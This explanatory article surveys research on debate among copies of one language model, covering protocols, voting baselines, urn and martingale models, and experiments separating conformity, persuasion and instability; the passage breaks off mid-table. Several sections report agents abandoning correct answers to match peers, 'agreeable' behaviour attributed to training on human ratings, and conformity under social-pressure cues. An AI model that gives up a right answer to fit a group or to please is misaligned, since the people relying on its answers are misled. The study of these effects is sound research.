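# Conformity and convergence when copies of one language model debate

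## How copies of one language model debate a question

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In this literature, an agent is one running instance of a language model, with its own instructions and record of the conversation. Researchers took up the procedure in 2023 to get better answers from existing models without further training.

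The agents on a panel can run different models, but they are commonly copies of one model. Copies share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any input. Two copies that receive identical text compute identical probabilities for the next word. They can still write different answers, because the program draws each word at random from those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. In the ordinary debate condition of *When Debate Helps* (2026), for instance, all agents sample one base model at a temperature of 0.7, each with its own seed for the random-number generator. Otherwise, copies can differ only in their prompts (one might be told to answer as a doctor, another as a mathematician) and in their context, the text each has accumulated so far. They share their training data and so their gaps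 in knowledge, which is why Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *RECONCILE*, attribute an "inherent model bias" to panels of this kind.

### The protocol

Many later studies base their design on *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper that first circulated as a preprint in May 2023.

1. Each agent answers the question alone. These are the Round 0 answers (Du and colleagues start counting at Round 1).
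2. The software that runs the debate pastes the other agents' answers, reasoning included, into each agent's prompt.
3. Each agent writes a new answer. The prompt asks it to use the others' opinions as "additional advice" and to give an "updated response".
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most frequent answer wins.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) write the same procedure as a formula. Let y(i, t) be the answer of agent i after round t, and let V be the rule that picks the most frequent answer. All agents revise simultaneously, so y(i, t) depends on the question and the previous answers y(j, t − 1) of every agent j that agent i can see, including itself. After T rounds, a panel of N agents gives the answer V(y(1, T), …, y(N, T)). With T = 0, the agents exchange no answers, and the formula reduces to a majority vote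 over the Round 0 answers.

When every agent can see every other agent's answer, the copies' inputs become very similar after Round 0. Each agent has the question and the same N answers, and the inputs differ only in the order of the answers and in which one is the agent's own. Since the copies also have identical weights, their outputs should be more similar than before. Some convergence, meaning a rise in agreement within the panel, should therefore result from the set-up alone, regardless of the answers' merits.

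### What Du and colleagues reported

The main experiments used GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model of early 2023, with three agents and two rounds (Round 0 and one exchange). The tasks included sums with six numbers, grade-school word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, naming a legal square for a chess piece, and writing short biographies of computer scientists. The scores below are percentages. The biographies have no vote score because free text has no most frequent answer.

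| Task | One agent | One agent, after reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |

Debate leads on every line, but each task except the biographies used only one hundred questions. On GSM8K, debate leads the vote by four points, and the stated margin on each score is nearly as large. Even so, debate also beat the vote on two further sets of GSM8K problems, by five and eight points. Ten agents debating for two rounds, which produces twenty answers, beat a vote over fifty answers by four points on each of arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU. With GPT-4, debate scored 56% on the harder MATH problems, against 45% for the vote. Several generations of models have since replaced the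 ones tested, and these findings now matter mainly as the claim that later experiments tested.

In the same paper, Du and colleagues called their agents relatively "agreeable" and suspected that the cause was training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people like. To test this, they compared a Llama 7B model without such training with the chat version that had it. After debate on GSM8K, the plain model's agents reached consensus 51.3% of the time and the chat model's 62.7%; on MMLU, the rates were 74.3% and 100%. Although the chat model's agents always agreed on MMLU, their accuracy after debate was only 47.7%. GPT-3.5 similarly had 96.0% consensus but 45.2% accuracy on legal chess moves.

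The wording of the prompt also affected the results. A version that gave more weight to the other agents' opinions led to faster consensus on GSM8K but worse final answers. Du and colleagues also found that when many instances of the model gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to persuade any one of them to change it. Their paper includes debates in which every agent began wrong and the group still reached the right answer, and others in which a right answer at Round 0 was lost.

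Debate scored 71.1% on MMLU when agents saw each other's reasoning and final answers. When they saw only the final answers, it scored 63.0%, which is below the plain vote. An agent that sees only an answer has no argument to check, so the difference is some evidence that the arguments helped.

### Debate before a judge

"Debate" has an older, different meaning in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. In their game, two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing a flaw in the other's case.

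Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the argument about passports, not come up with it. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their one experiment, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. In theory, though, the honest agent might need an exponential amount of computation to defend a true answer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to solve this problem in *Scalable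 AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

Copies also appear in Irving's scheme. A novice cannot tell whether a move by the Go program AlphaZero is good, but another copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove, and the copies can continue in turn until the final score settles the question. The copies are useful because the rules of Go reward a copy for finding what the other missed. An agent that changes its mind halfway through Irving's game loses. In the protocol of Du and colleagues, nothing rewards an agent for keeping its answer, and the prompt encourages it to update. Irving's debate is chiefly a way to train strong agents under a weaker judge, and once trained, they can answer questions without debating. Du's protocol involves no training or judge, and its product is the panel's answer.

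### One agreement, several possible causes

Suppose five copies receive this invented problem. A shop raises a price by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%, and the item now costs 48 euros. What did it cost at first? The right answer is 50, since 50 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 48. The tempting wrong answer is 48, which comes from assuming that the two changes cancel.

| Agent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
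| A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 48 | 48 | 50 |

Agreement has risen from three of the five agents to all five. The panel's answer is still 50, which a majority vote at Round 0 would also have given.

D and E may have changed their answers through correction: D read A's working, saw that 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96 rather than 1, and found its own mistake, and E did the same a round later. Or they may have changed through conformity, which means adopting a peer's answer because peers hold it, beyond the changes that reconsidering alone would produce. In that case D and E went over to 50 because most of their peers said 50, and would have gone over to any other number with the same backing. Both accounts yield this table, and they predict different results only if the Round 0 answers are different. If three agents had begun with 48 and two with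 50, a conforming panel would have finished unanimous on 48 and a correcting panel on 50. D and E might also have caught the slip on a second look with no peers at all, in which case the exchange contributed nothing.

Now suppose that all five agents cancel the percentages at Round 0, because their shared weights make that mistake likely. This is a shared error. No agent disagrees, so they have no rival answer to examine, and Round 2 may well end five to none for 48. Someone without the answer key sees five agents agreeing on one answer, as in the last column of the table.

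Agreement among copies is stronger evidence that an answer is right when their errors are independent. Take yes-or-no questions on which each of five agents is right 70% of the time. If the agents err independently, all five are right with probability 0.7⁵, about 0.168, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.002, so a unanimous panel is wrong about 1.4% of the time. If they always err together, a unanimous panel is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single agent. Copies presumably fall somewhere between these extremes at Round 0. The 1.4% figure doesn't apply to later rounds, because each agent has by then read the others' answers.

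### What debate has to beat

Most early claims for debate rest on comparing it with one agent answering once, which is a weak baseline. A panel may outperform that baseline because its agents exchange answers, but also because it produces more answers and gets a second try at each.

A majority vote over the Round 0 answers controls for the first advantage. It requires no extra model calls, because the debate already produces those answers, and any improvement in the final score over the vote is due to the later rounds. Choi and colleagues found that this vote alone accounts for most of the gain that others had credited to debate.

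Debate gives each agent a second try at the question, so it should be compared with a self-reflection control, in which each agent reconsiders its answer as often as a debater would but sees no peer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Qwen model scored 57.3% on a set of hard MMLU questions as a single agent and 60.7% after debate among copies. Copies that corrected themselves in isolation reached 66.7%, with roughly a third of the tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model processes). Du and colleagues had earlier run a similar check on GPT-3.5 and got the opposite result, with debate beating an ensemble of reflecting agents by about six points on both arithmetic and MMLU. The result evidently depends on the model and the prompts, so each new claim that debate helps needs its own control.

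Five agents who answer at Round 0 and revise twice write fifteen answers, so a fair comparison is with a vote over fifteen independent answers, not five. This kind of vote is called self-consistency, and the number of answers in it can change which method scores higher. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that debate among ChatGPT instances did slightly better than a vote over three answers, the baseline in Du's original preprint, but clearly worse than a vote over as many answers as the debate had used. The 2024 version of Du's paper uses a vote over six answers, which matches its three agents and two rounds. The vote's arithmetic score rose from 69.0% in the preprint to 75.0% in the 2024 version, probably because the vote was larger.

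Another control is to give the whole budget to a single agent and let it reason for longer. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), debate with a small Qwen model scored 93.7% on GSM8K and the single agent scored 88.9%, but a vote among agents that exchanged no messages gave the same advantage. This control is awkward because models tend to stop before using the whole budget. In *The Cost of Consensus*, none of the single agents given ten times the usual output allowance used all of it.

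Comparing debate with voting at equal token counts still requires some care. Du and colleagues counted the tokens that the agents wrote, 548 per arithmetic question for debate and 564 for the vote, but debaters also have to read. In a fully connected panel of five, each agent reads five earlier answers before it revises, or twenty-five per round for the panel, whereas voters read only the question. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine samples, across 23 models, and found no advantage for debate at that budget. But *PACE* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and adds that two systems with equal token counts can still differ in running time and price.

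## Convergence: how agreement can grow while accuracy does not

If a vote over independent answers often matches a debate that uses as much compute, the exchange of answers may add little. Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. In their model of debate, agents update on one another's answers each round and increasingly agree, but each agent's expected chance of being right does not change.

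### Beliefs as counts

Each agent in the model holds a count for every possible answer. Counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one mean that the agent slightly favours the right answer, while counts of 300 and 200 mean that it favours the right answer in the same ratio but much more firmly. To answer, the agent draws a probability for each possible answer from a Dirichlet distribution, whose shape depends on the counts, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance of giving an answer is its count divided by the total of all the counts. The randomness represents the sampling that makes real copies answer differently.

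After each round, an agent counts how many of the agents it can see, including itself, gave each answer, and adds these numbers to its running totals. This follows Bayes' rule if the agent treats each answer as an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. The update does not depend on the reasoning behind an answer.

The first theorem concerns voting. Suppose that a question has K possible answers, that N agents start with the same counts, and that the right answer is the most likely one. Let Δ be its lead in probability over the runner-up. If N is larger than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

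1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

This bound approaches 1 as the panel grows, even when each agent is right less than half the time. It is of little use for small panels. If agents choose between two answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the lead is 0.2 and the theorem needs more than fifty agents. Choi and colleagues also prove a bound for panels of any size whose agents are right more than half the time, but for five agents who are each right with probability 0.6, it guarantees a majority-vote accuracy of only about 0.10, while the actual accuracy is 0.68. Essentially, the theorem shows that voting magnifies a lead, even when the leading answer is wrong.

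Its assumption of independence is more realistic than it may look. Copies with the same prompt draw their Round 0 answers separately from one distribution, so their answers to any single question are independent. The model represents shared errors as questions on which that distribution favours a wrong answer.

The second theorem concerns debate. Let p be an agent's belief in the right answer, meaning its chance of giving that answer, and let S be its total count, so that the right answer's count is pS. The agent now reads n answers. If the agents that gave them have an average belief of p as well, it can expect pn of the n answers to be right, and its expected new belief is

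(pS + pn)/(S + n) = p.

A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. The theorem requires only that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies that start with the same counts and all read one another meet this condition in every round, because they add the same answers to their counts and remain identical. An agent that reads only its own earlier answers also meets it. The condition can fail after one round on a ring, where each agent sees only itself and its two neighbours.

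### Five agents and an urn

If five such copies each have counts of 3 right to 2 wrong, each is right with probability 0.6. Any two of them agree at Round 0 if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The majority vote is right if at least three copies are right, which has probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

All five agents then read all five answers. If r of the answers were right, each agent's counts become 3 + r and 7 − r, and its belief becomes (3 + r)/10.

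| Right answers at Round 0 | Probability | New belief | Chance that two agents now agree | Chance that the new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.942 |

Weighting each row by its probability gives the averages after one round. The expected number of right answers is 3, so the expected belief is (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6, as before. Expected agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.544, while the chance that the vote is right falls from 0.683 to 0.667.

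So the panel agrees more, its members are no more accurate, and its vote is slightly worse. The vote gets worse because all five agents now hold the same belief, which depends on chance in Round 0, and an unlucky Round 0 makes them all more likely to be wrong together. On questions that the copies tend to get wrong, the vote improves instead. With counts of 2 right to 3 wrong, one round raises the vote's chance of being right from 0.317 to 0.333.

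Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Someone draws a ball from an urn, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Early draws affect the odds of later ones, so the proportion of colours in any single urn may drift far from where it began, but the average over many urns stays the same. The drift slows as the urn fills. In the example, expected agreement reaches 0.554 after a second round and would never pass 0.58, however long the debate ran.

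### Voting against debate on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and then with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The seven benchmarks were arithmetic, GSM8K, two MMLU subjects (professional medicine and formal logic), two tests of everyday common sense (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA), and HH-RLHF, which asks which of two replies people judged more helpful and harmless. The vote used only the five Round 0 answers, a third of what the panel writes over two rounds of debate. These are the average accuracies:

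| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.7205 | 0.6203 |
| Debate, two rounds | 0.7377 | 0.6929 |
| Debate, five rounds | 0.7050 | 0.6761 |
| Debate on a ring, two rounds | 0.7330 | 0.6990 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 0.6551 | 0.6094 |
| Majority vote | 0.7691 | 0.7242 |

Voting scores highest for both models, and extra rounds of debate lower the score. Centralized debate, in which one agent combines the others' answers in each round, scores below a single agent.

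With Qwen, however, the vote's lead over two-round debate comes from the arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 0.99 and debate 0.76. Over the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 0.734 and the vote 0.732. Debate was ahead on the two MMLU subjects, CommonsenseQA and HH-RLHF by one to three points each, about what chance can produce with 126 to 300 questions per benchmark. Qwen's averages are therefore better evidence that two rounds of debate add nothing to a vote than that they do harm. Llama's results favour the vote more broadly, on five of the seven benchmarks.

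Voting works well for arithmetic because agents that get a sum wrong rarely give the same wrong answer. A single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time. If five such agents err independently and never make the same mistake, two right answers are enough to win the vote, and at least two agents will be right in more than 99% of cases. Multiple-choice questions, however, have only a few wrong options, so copies can easily settle on the same one.

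The variants mostly gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 0.9433 on GSM8K and two-round debate scored 0.9400. Among three GPT-4 agents, the vote and a single round of debate differed by at most a point on four benchmarks. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-7B copies different personas, such as mathematician, lawyer and economist, the vote scored much higher on GSM8K (0.9367 against 0.8033), but debate did better on professional medicine (0.8419 against 0.8235), a difference of five questions. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a separate 2024 audit by Smit and colleagues also found that debate often failed to beat simpler ways of combining answers.

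Answer extraction may explain some of the older results in favour of debate. Choi and colleagues instructed every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, so that the scoring program could find it. When they scored Qwen on GSM8K with the extraction method of Du and colleagues, debate scored 0.7533 and the vote 0.6700. With the fixed format, debate scored 0.8867 and the vote 0.9400. The older method had marked correct answers as wrong because it could not find them. This doesn't prove that the GPT-3.5 gains of 2023 were an artefact, since Choi and colleagues tested a different model, but a four-point lead on GSM8K is well within the range that answer extraction can create.

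### How far real panels follow the model

The martingale theorem predicts that the agents' average accuracy will stay level from round to round. Choi and colleagues plotted this average over five rounds and describe the lines as essentially flat. Several are, including Qwen's on HellaSwag (0.7900 to 0.7873) and professional medicine (0.8022 to 0.8015). But Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 0.4937 to 0.4048, and Llama's on arithmetic rose by more than six points after the first round.

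Constant accuracy across rounds is also weaker evidence than it appears, because once agents stop changing their answers, their accuracy stays the same whatever process led them there. The HellaSwag average was exactly 0.7880 in three consecutive rounds, which suggests that this had happened. Choi and colleagues ran a more direct test on formal logic. They repeated the next round five times from the same starting point and compared the average result with the accuracy before it. The changes ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 2.3 points, which fits the theorem reasonably well.

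The largest change seems to come before the plotted lines begin. A single Qwen agent scored 0.814 on arithmetic, but the series starts at 0.540, apparently because its first point already follows one exchange. Counting peers' answers cannot explain this fall, because the Round 0 vote was right on 99 of 100 questions, and an agent that counted would nearly always have found that the right answer had the most votes. Many agents abandoned right answers that had the panel's support. Perhaps they recalculated carelessly with several long solutions in front of them, or ran into the limit of 512 tokens per answer. Whatever the cause, the model does not fit how Qwen's agents behaved on arithmetic, the benchmark that contributes most to the vote's lead.

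The theorem also predicts no change for an agent that rereads only its own answers. Yet reconsidering in this way raised accuracy in *The Cost of Consensus* and lowered the MMLU score of Du and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents.

Choi and colleagues conclude from their theorem that debate needs a push towards the truth. To see how much a perfect push could achieve, they used the answer key to prevent any agent that gave the right answer from changing it. After five rounds, Qwen's average score was 0.829, against 0.708 for ordinary debate in the same set of runs. On formal logic, the score rose from 0.500 to 0.683. Part of this gain is an artefact of the method, because even an agent that switched at random between two options would eventually land on the right one and have to keep it.

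Two other rules work without the answer key. Under the Conformist rule, an agent that agreed with the last round's majority keeps its answer. Under the Follower rule, an agent adopts the last majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise generates a new response. Their five-round averages were 0.752 and 0.758, well above ordinary debate but below the plain vote's 0.769. Debate therefore improved when agents deferred more to the majority.

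If every agent in the urn example adopts the most frequent Round 0 answer, the average agent's accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.683, which is the accuracy of the Round 0 vote. But the panel's answer stays the same, and no agent has found a mistake. A rise in the average agent's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that agents are correcting errors. A better test is whether the panel's final answer is more accurate than the Round 0 vote.

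### What upward drift requires

Real agents read each other's arguments as well as answers, and the arguments helped Du and colleagues' panels on MMLU. A model of debate that gives every answer equal weight leaves those arguments out. Three works from 2025 and 2026 replace equal weighting with something else.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, assume that each agent answers according to some interpretation of the question, which they call a latent concept. After reading the panel's responses, an agent scores each concept by multiplying together the likelihood of each response under that concept, how well the concept fits the question, and the agent's own prior belief in it. The agent then answers in line with the highest-scoring concepts. A response that makes sense only under the true concept can therefore outweigh several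 that would fit any concept. Hu and colleagues prove that the debated answer is right more often than the Round 0 vote, provided that at least one first response, which they call the seed, fits the true concept better than any other concept.

The proof also assumes that responses are independent once the concept is fixed. Hu and colleagues concede that this may fail if agents copy each other or share strong biases, and a debate among copies makes both more likely. The seed condition also doesn't specify how strongly the seed must favour the true concept. If four responses each favour a wrong concept by two to one, together they favour it by sixteen to one, which outweighs a seed that favours the true concept by ten to one.

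Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, reconcile the two theories by applying them to different situations. They argue that debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when some response carries better information, most simply when at least one agent starts with a correct answer. Their system therefore lets one leading agent answer alone and consults a peer only when the leader's word probabilities indicate doubt. But the presence of a right answer isn't enough to make debate corrective; agents must also give it more weight than a wrong one. In the urn example, 99% of panels contain at least one right answer at Round 0, and the expected belief still doesn't move.

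*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that extra weight to the urn directly. In each round, an agent adds counts for its peers' answers and further counts for its own private critique of what it has read. Its belief in the right answer rises if the critique gives that answer a larger share than the agent's current belief does. If each agent in the example adds five critique counts, 3.5 of them for the right answer, the expected counts after one round are 3 + 3.5 + 3 = 9.5 right and 2 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5 wrong, and the belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633. If the critique's share again exceeds the belief by 0.1 in the next round, the belief rises only to 0.653, because the urn already holds more counts. The theorem's guaranteed gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

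Meanwhile, the vote loses some of its power as the agents' answers become more correlated. Liu and colleagues show that N agents whose answers have correlation ρ are equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. In the original example, one round of counting raises ρ from 0 to 0.05, which reduces five agents to the equivalent of 4.2. At a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.7. If the small gain from each round shrinks while the loss from correlation grows, the debate would improve early and then decline, a pattern Liu and colleagues describe as common.

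Liu and colleagues try to create the critique by training. The model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, reads two of them, and answers again. It is rewarded when a final answer is correct. In one version, the two solutions represent the model's two most frequent answers, so it has to decide between them. Across three Qwen models, they report that five copies trained this way did better in debate than copies trained only to solve problems alone. The trained models also became better at working alone, so a higher score after debate could partly reflect a better Round 0. Other changes affect either the starting belief or the drift, but not both. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) calculates that more varied first answers raise the starting belief, while weighting answers by confidence adds drift if more confident answers are more often correct.

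*When Debate Helps* treats the martingale as the case in which agents cannot tell good evidence from bad, and examines whether real models do better. In its version of the urn, reading the arguments adds evidence to each answer's count, and belief in the right answer rises only if that answer's share of the new evidence exceeds the current belief in it. An agent whose critique puts 70% of its weight on the right answer would therefore help a panel whose belief in that answer is 60% and harm one whose belief is 90%.

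The best evidence that models can judge an argument by its content comes from a test on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The experimenters took right and wrong arguments from recorded debates, removed every mention of an answer so that the models could not count votes, and matched each pair for length. Both models still favoured the right answer more after reading the right argument than after reading the wrong one, on both question sets. In a related test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 0.325 to 0.655. That result is less informative, because an agent that follows its peers without checking them would also improve.

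Whether this ability makes debate better than voting depends on the model. In *When Debate Helps*, Qwen2.5-3B showed no gain over its Round 0 vote, as the martingale predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B showed a gain that lasted across rounds. Ordinary debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight benchmarks, and a vote over twenty answers averaged 71.6%. Most of that difference comes from one benchmark of sixty questions on morals, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without it, debate leads by 0.8 points. The vote's lead with Qwen2.5-7B also depended on a single benchmark.

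*When Debate Helps* also tracked how often at least one agent had the right answer. The oracle gap is that rate minus the panel's accuracy. It is the most that accuracy could rise if the panel always picked the right answer when one of its agents had it. The agents in the panels below were near-copies of one model, made by adding a little random noise to its weights, and they debated 300 MMLU questions.

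| | Round 0 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: vote is right | 72.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B: some agent is right | 84.0% | 77.7% | 76.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B: vote is right | 55.3% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B: some agent is right | 70.0% | 59.7% | 59.3% |

Debate did improve the panel's vote here, by 4.0 points for Qwen and three for OLMo. The oracle gap, which is the share of questions with at least one right answer minus the vote's accuracy, fell from 11.7 points to zero for Qwen and from 14.7 to one for OLMo. It narrowed mostly because fewer questions had any right answer after debate, with that share falling by 7.7 points for Qwen. In the urn model, agents draw their answers from shared counts and would still disagree some of the time, so these panels converged much further than the model predicts.

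An oracle gap at Round 0 doesn't guarantee that debate will improve accuracy either. On the MATH500 problems, OLMo panels had gaps of 3.3 to 6.3 points, but all four kinds of panel finished less accurate than their own Round 0 vote.

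## Conformity: telling peer influence from instability and persuasion

A closing oracle gap shows that agents have given up answers, some of them right, but it doesn't show why any one agent did so. In the shop-price example, agent E might have moved from 48 to 50 through conformity, persuasion by A's working, or instability, meaning its second attempt happened to come out differently.

Experimenters can separate these causes by changing what an agent sees. If it sees no peer responses, any change in its answer is instability. If it sees peers' answers without their reasoning, a peer's argument can't have persuaded it, although a bare answer may still prompt it to recheck its work. The Round 0 answers show which agents already agreed before the debate.

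### Normative and informational influence

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant had to say which of three lines matched a standard line after several confederates had named the same wrong one. Participants gave the confederates' answer on about 32% of these trials. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, complained that researchers were using "group" influence to name many different social factors. They distinguished normative influence, in which a person goes along with others to win acceptance or avoid conflict, from informational influence, in which a person takes others' judgements as evidence of what is true. Both are conformity because the person changes their answer because of others' answers, not because of an argument.

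A language model has no standing in a group to protect, but the distinction can still apply to its behaviour if it responds differently to prompts about social consequences than to prompts about what peers know. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested this with a choice that has no right answer. They told a model that it was one of twenty people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave it a private preference for one fruit and told it that fellow voters preferred the other. They then added one sentence, which told the model either that the group would see each person's vote or that the ballot was secret.

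With four peers against them, four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was open. GPT-5.1 barely responded to the type of ballot, but it switched much more often when the vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six also switched more often if the peers had inspected the room's walls and lighting, which is an informational cue. Llama 3.1 8B responded to none of these changes.

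So a mention of social consequences can change a model's vote. The experiment is weaker evidence about how models treat their own answers, because the experimenters assigned the preference rather than having the models work out an answer. They ran each condition 120 times, but five of the six models ran at or near temperature 0, where repeats add little information. Bito and colleagues also found that the two kinds of cue shifted the early internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B in different directions. But the cues differ in wording and subject, so the shifts would probably differ somewhat whatever drives the conformity.

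Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, measured how much weight models give to other people's decisions. Each of nine models received one private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, all equally reliable. Bayes' rule gives each source a weight of 1. When the sources were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave every source a weight below 1. When the sources were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers' decisions a weight above 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. Zhong and colleagues call this a normative-like amplification on top of a mainly informational process. But each level of reliability came with a different story (a diagnosis, a legal case or an investment), so the legal setting used at 55% might account for the change. A model can also overweight advice without having anything like a wish for approval.

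Ordinary debate prompts mention neither ballots nor performance reviews, so when copies conform, it is probably mostly because they treat each other's answers as evidence (informational conformity). A human colleague may know something one does not, but the copies' Round 0 answers mainly show which answer their model favours, and a vote over those answers shows that too.

### The same agents with and without peers

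*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared peer influence directly with instability. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, even at temperature 0, which should remove nearly all the randomness from sampling. Eight of these questions lacked later records, leaving 1,040 questions and 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question.

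Each agent then answered again under three conditions, in separate calls that all started from its Round 0 answer:

- Self-reflection: the agent reconsiders and sees no peers.
- Stance-only: it sees the other four agents' answers but not their reasoning.
- Full reasoning: it sees their answers and their reasoning.

Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases after self-reflection, 46.9% after seeing only other agents' stances, and 50.6% after seeing their full reasoning. Without the self-reflection control, an experimenter might have attributed the entire 50.6% to debate.

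In 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer under self-reflection. In 960 of these, or 29.3%, it adopted a peer's answer when it saw the stances, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer in both of those conditions and adopted a peer's only after reading the reasoning. All three groups of changes went in every direction:

| What made the agent change | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
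|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Reconsidering alone corrected 275 more answers than it spoiled. Strict conformity corrected 54 more than it spoiled. Among the agents whose answers only reasoning could change, 20 more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, a difference that could easily be chance.

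The 37% applies only to questions on which copies had already disagreed, where an agent's answer is presumably least stable. The wording of the prompt also matters. On all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Each agent also had only one self-reflection call, and some that kept their answer would probably have changed it in another call, so the 960 cases must still include some instability.

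DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers under self-reflection, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8% when it saw peers' stances, so seeing them made it more stable. Among cases that were stable under self-reflection, strict conformity, estimated from the counts, was about 22% for DeepSeek and 39% for Qwen.

Hao and colleagues' totals imply that on about 560 of the other 3,852 questions, or 15%, all five copies of GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer before any exchange. These questions account for about half of those the panel still got wrong after full-reasoning debate.

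### When adopting a peer's answer helps

Of the 1,811 agents that were wrong at Round 0 and stable under self-reflection, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Agents with no right peer could not have adopted a right answer from one, so Hao and colleagues left out these wrong agents to compare harmful and beneficial adoption fairly. They grouped the remaining agents by how many of the four peers shared their answer. The figures are percentages of agents that were stable under self-reflection.

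| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right agents adopting a wrong answer: stances | The same: reasoning | Wrong agents adopting the right answer: stances | The same: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 95.9 | 60.1 | 75.8 |
| 1 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 47.9 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 18.9 | 14.8 |

When at least one peer shares its answer, an agent switches more readily to a right answer than to a wrong one. After adjusting for the level of support, Hao and colleagues put the difference at 8.75 percentage points when agents see their peers' stances and 8.33 when they see their peers' reasoning. Agents may be recognising the better answer, or those that start wrong may hold their answers less firmly. An agent with no support switches more readily to a wrong answer. Lone agents that started with the right answer gave it up 95.9% of the time after reading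 their peers' reasoning, although there were only 98 such agents.

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which an agent was wrong at Round 0 and stable under self-reflection. They wrote the four peers' answers themselves, using the answer key, and varied only how many were right.

| Right answers among the four peers | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
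| 1 | 14.0% |
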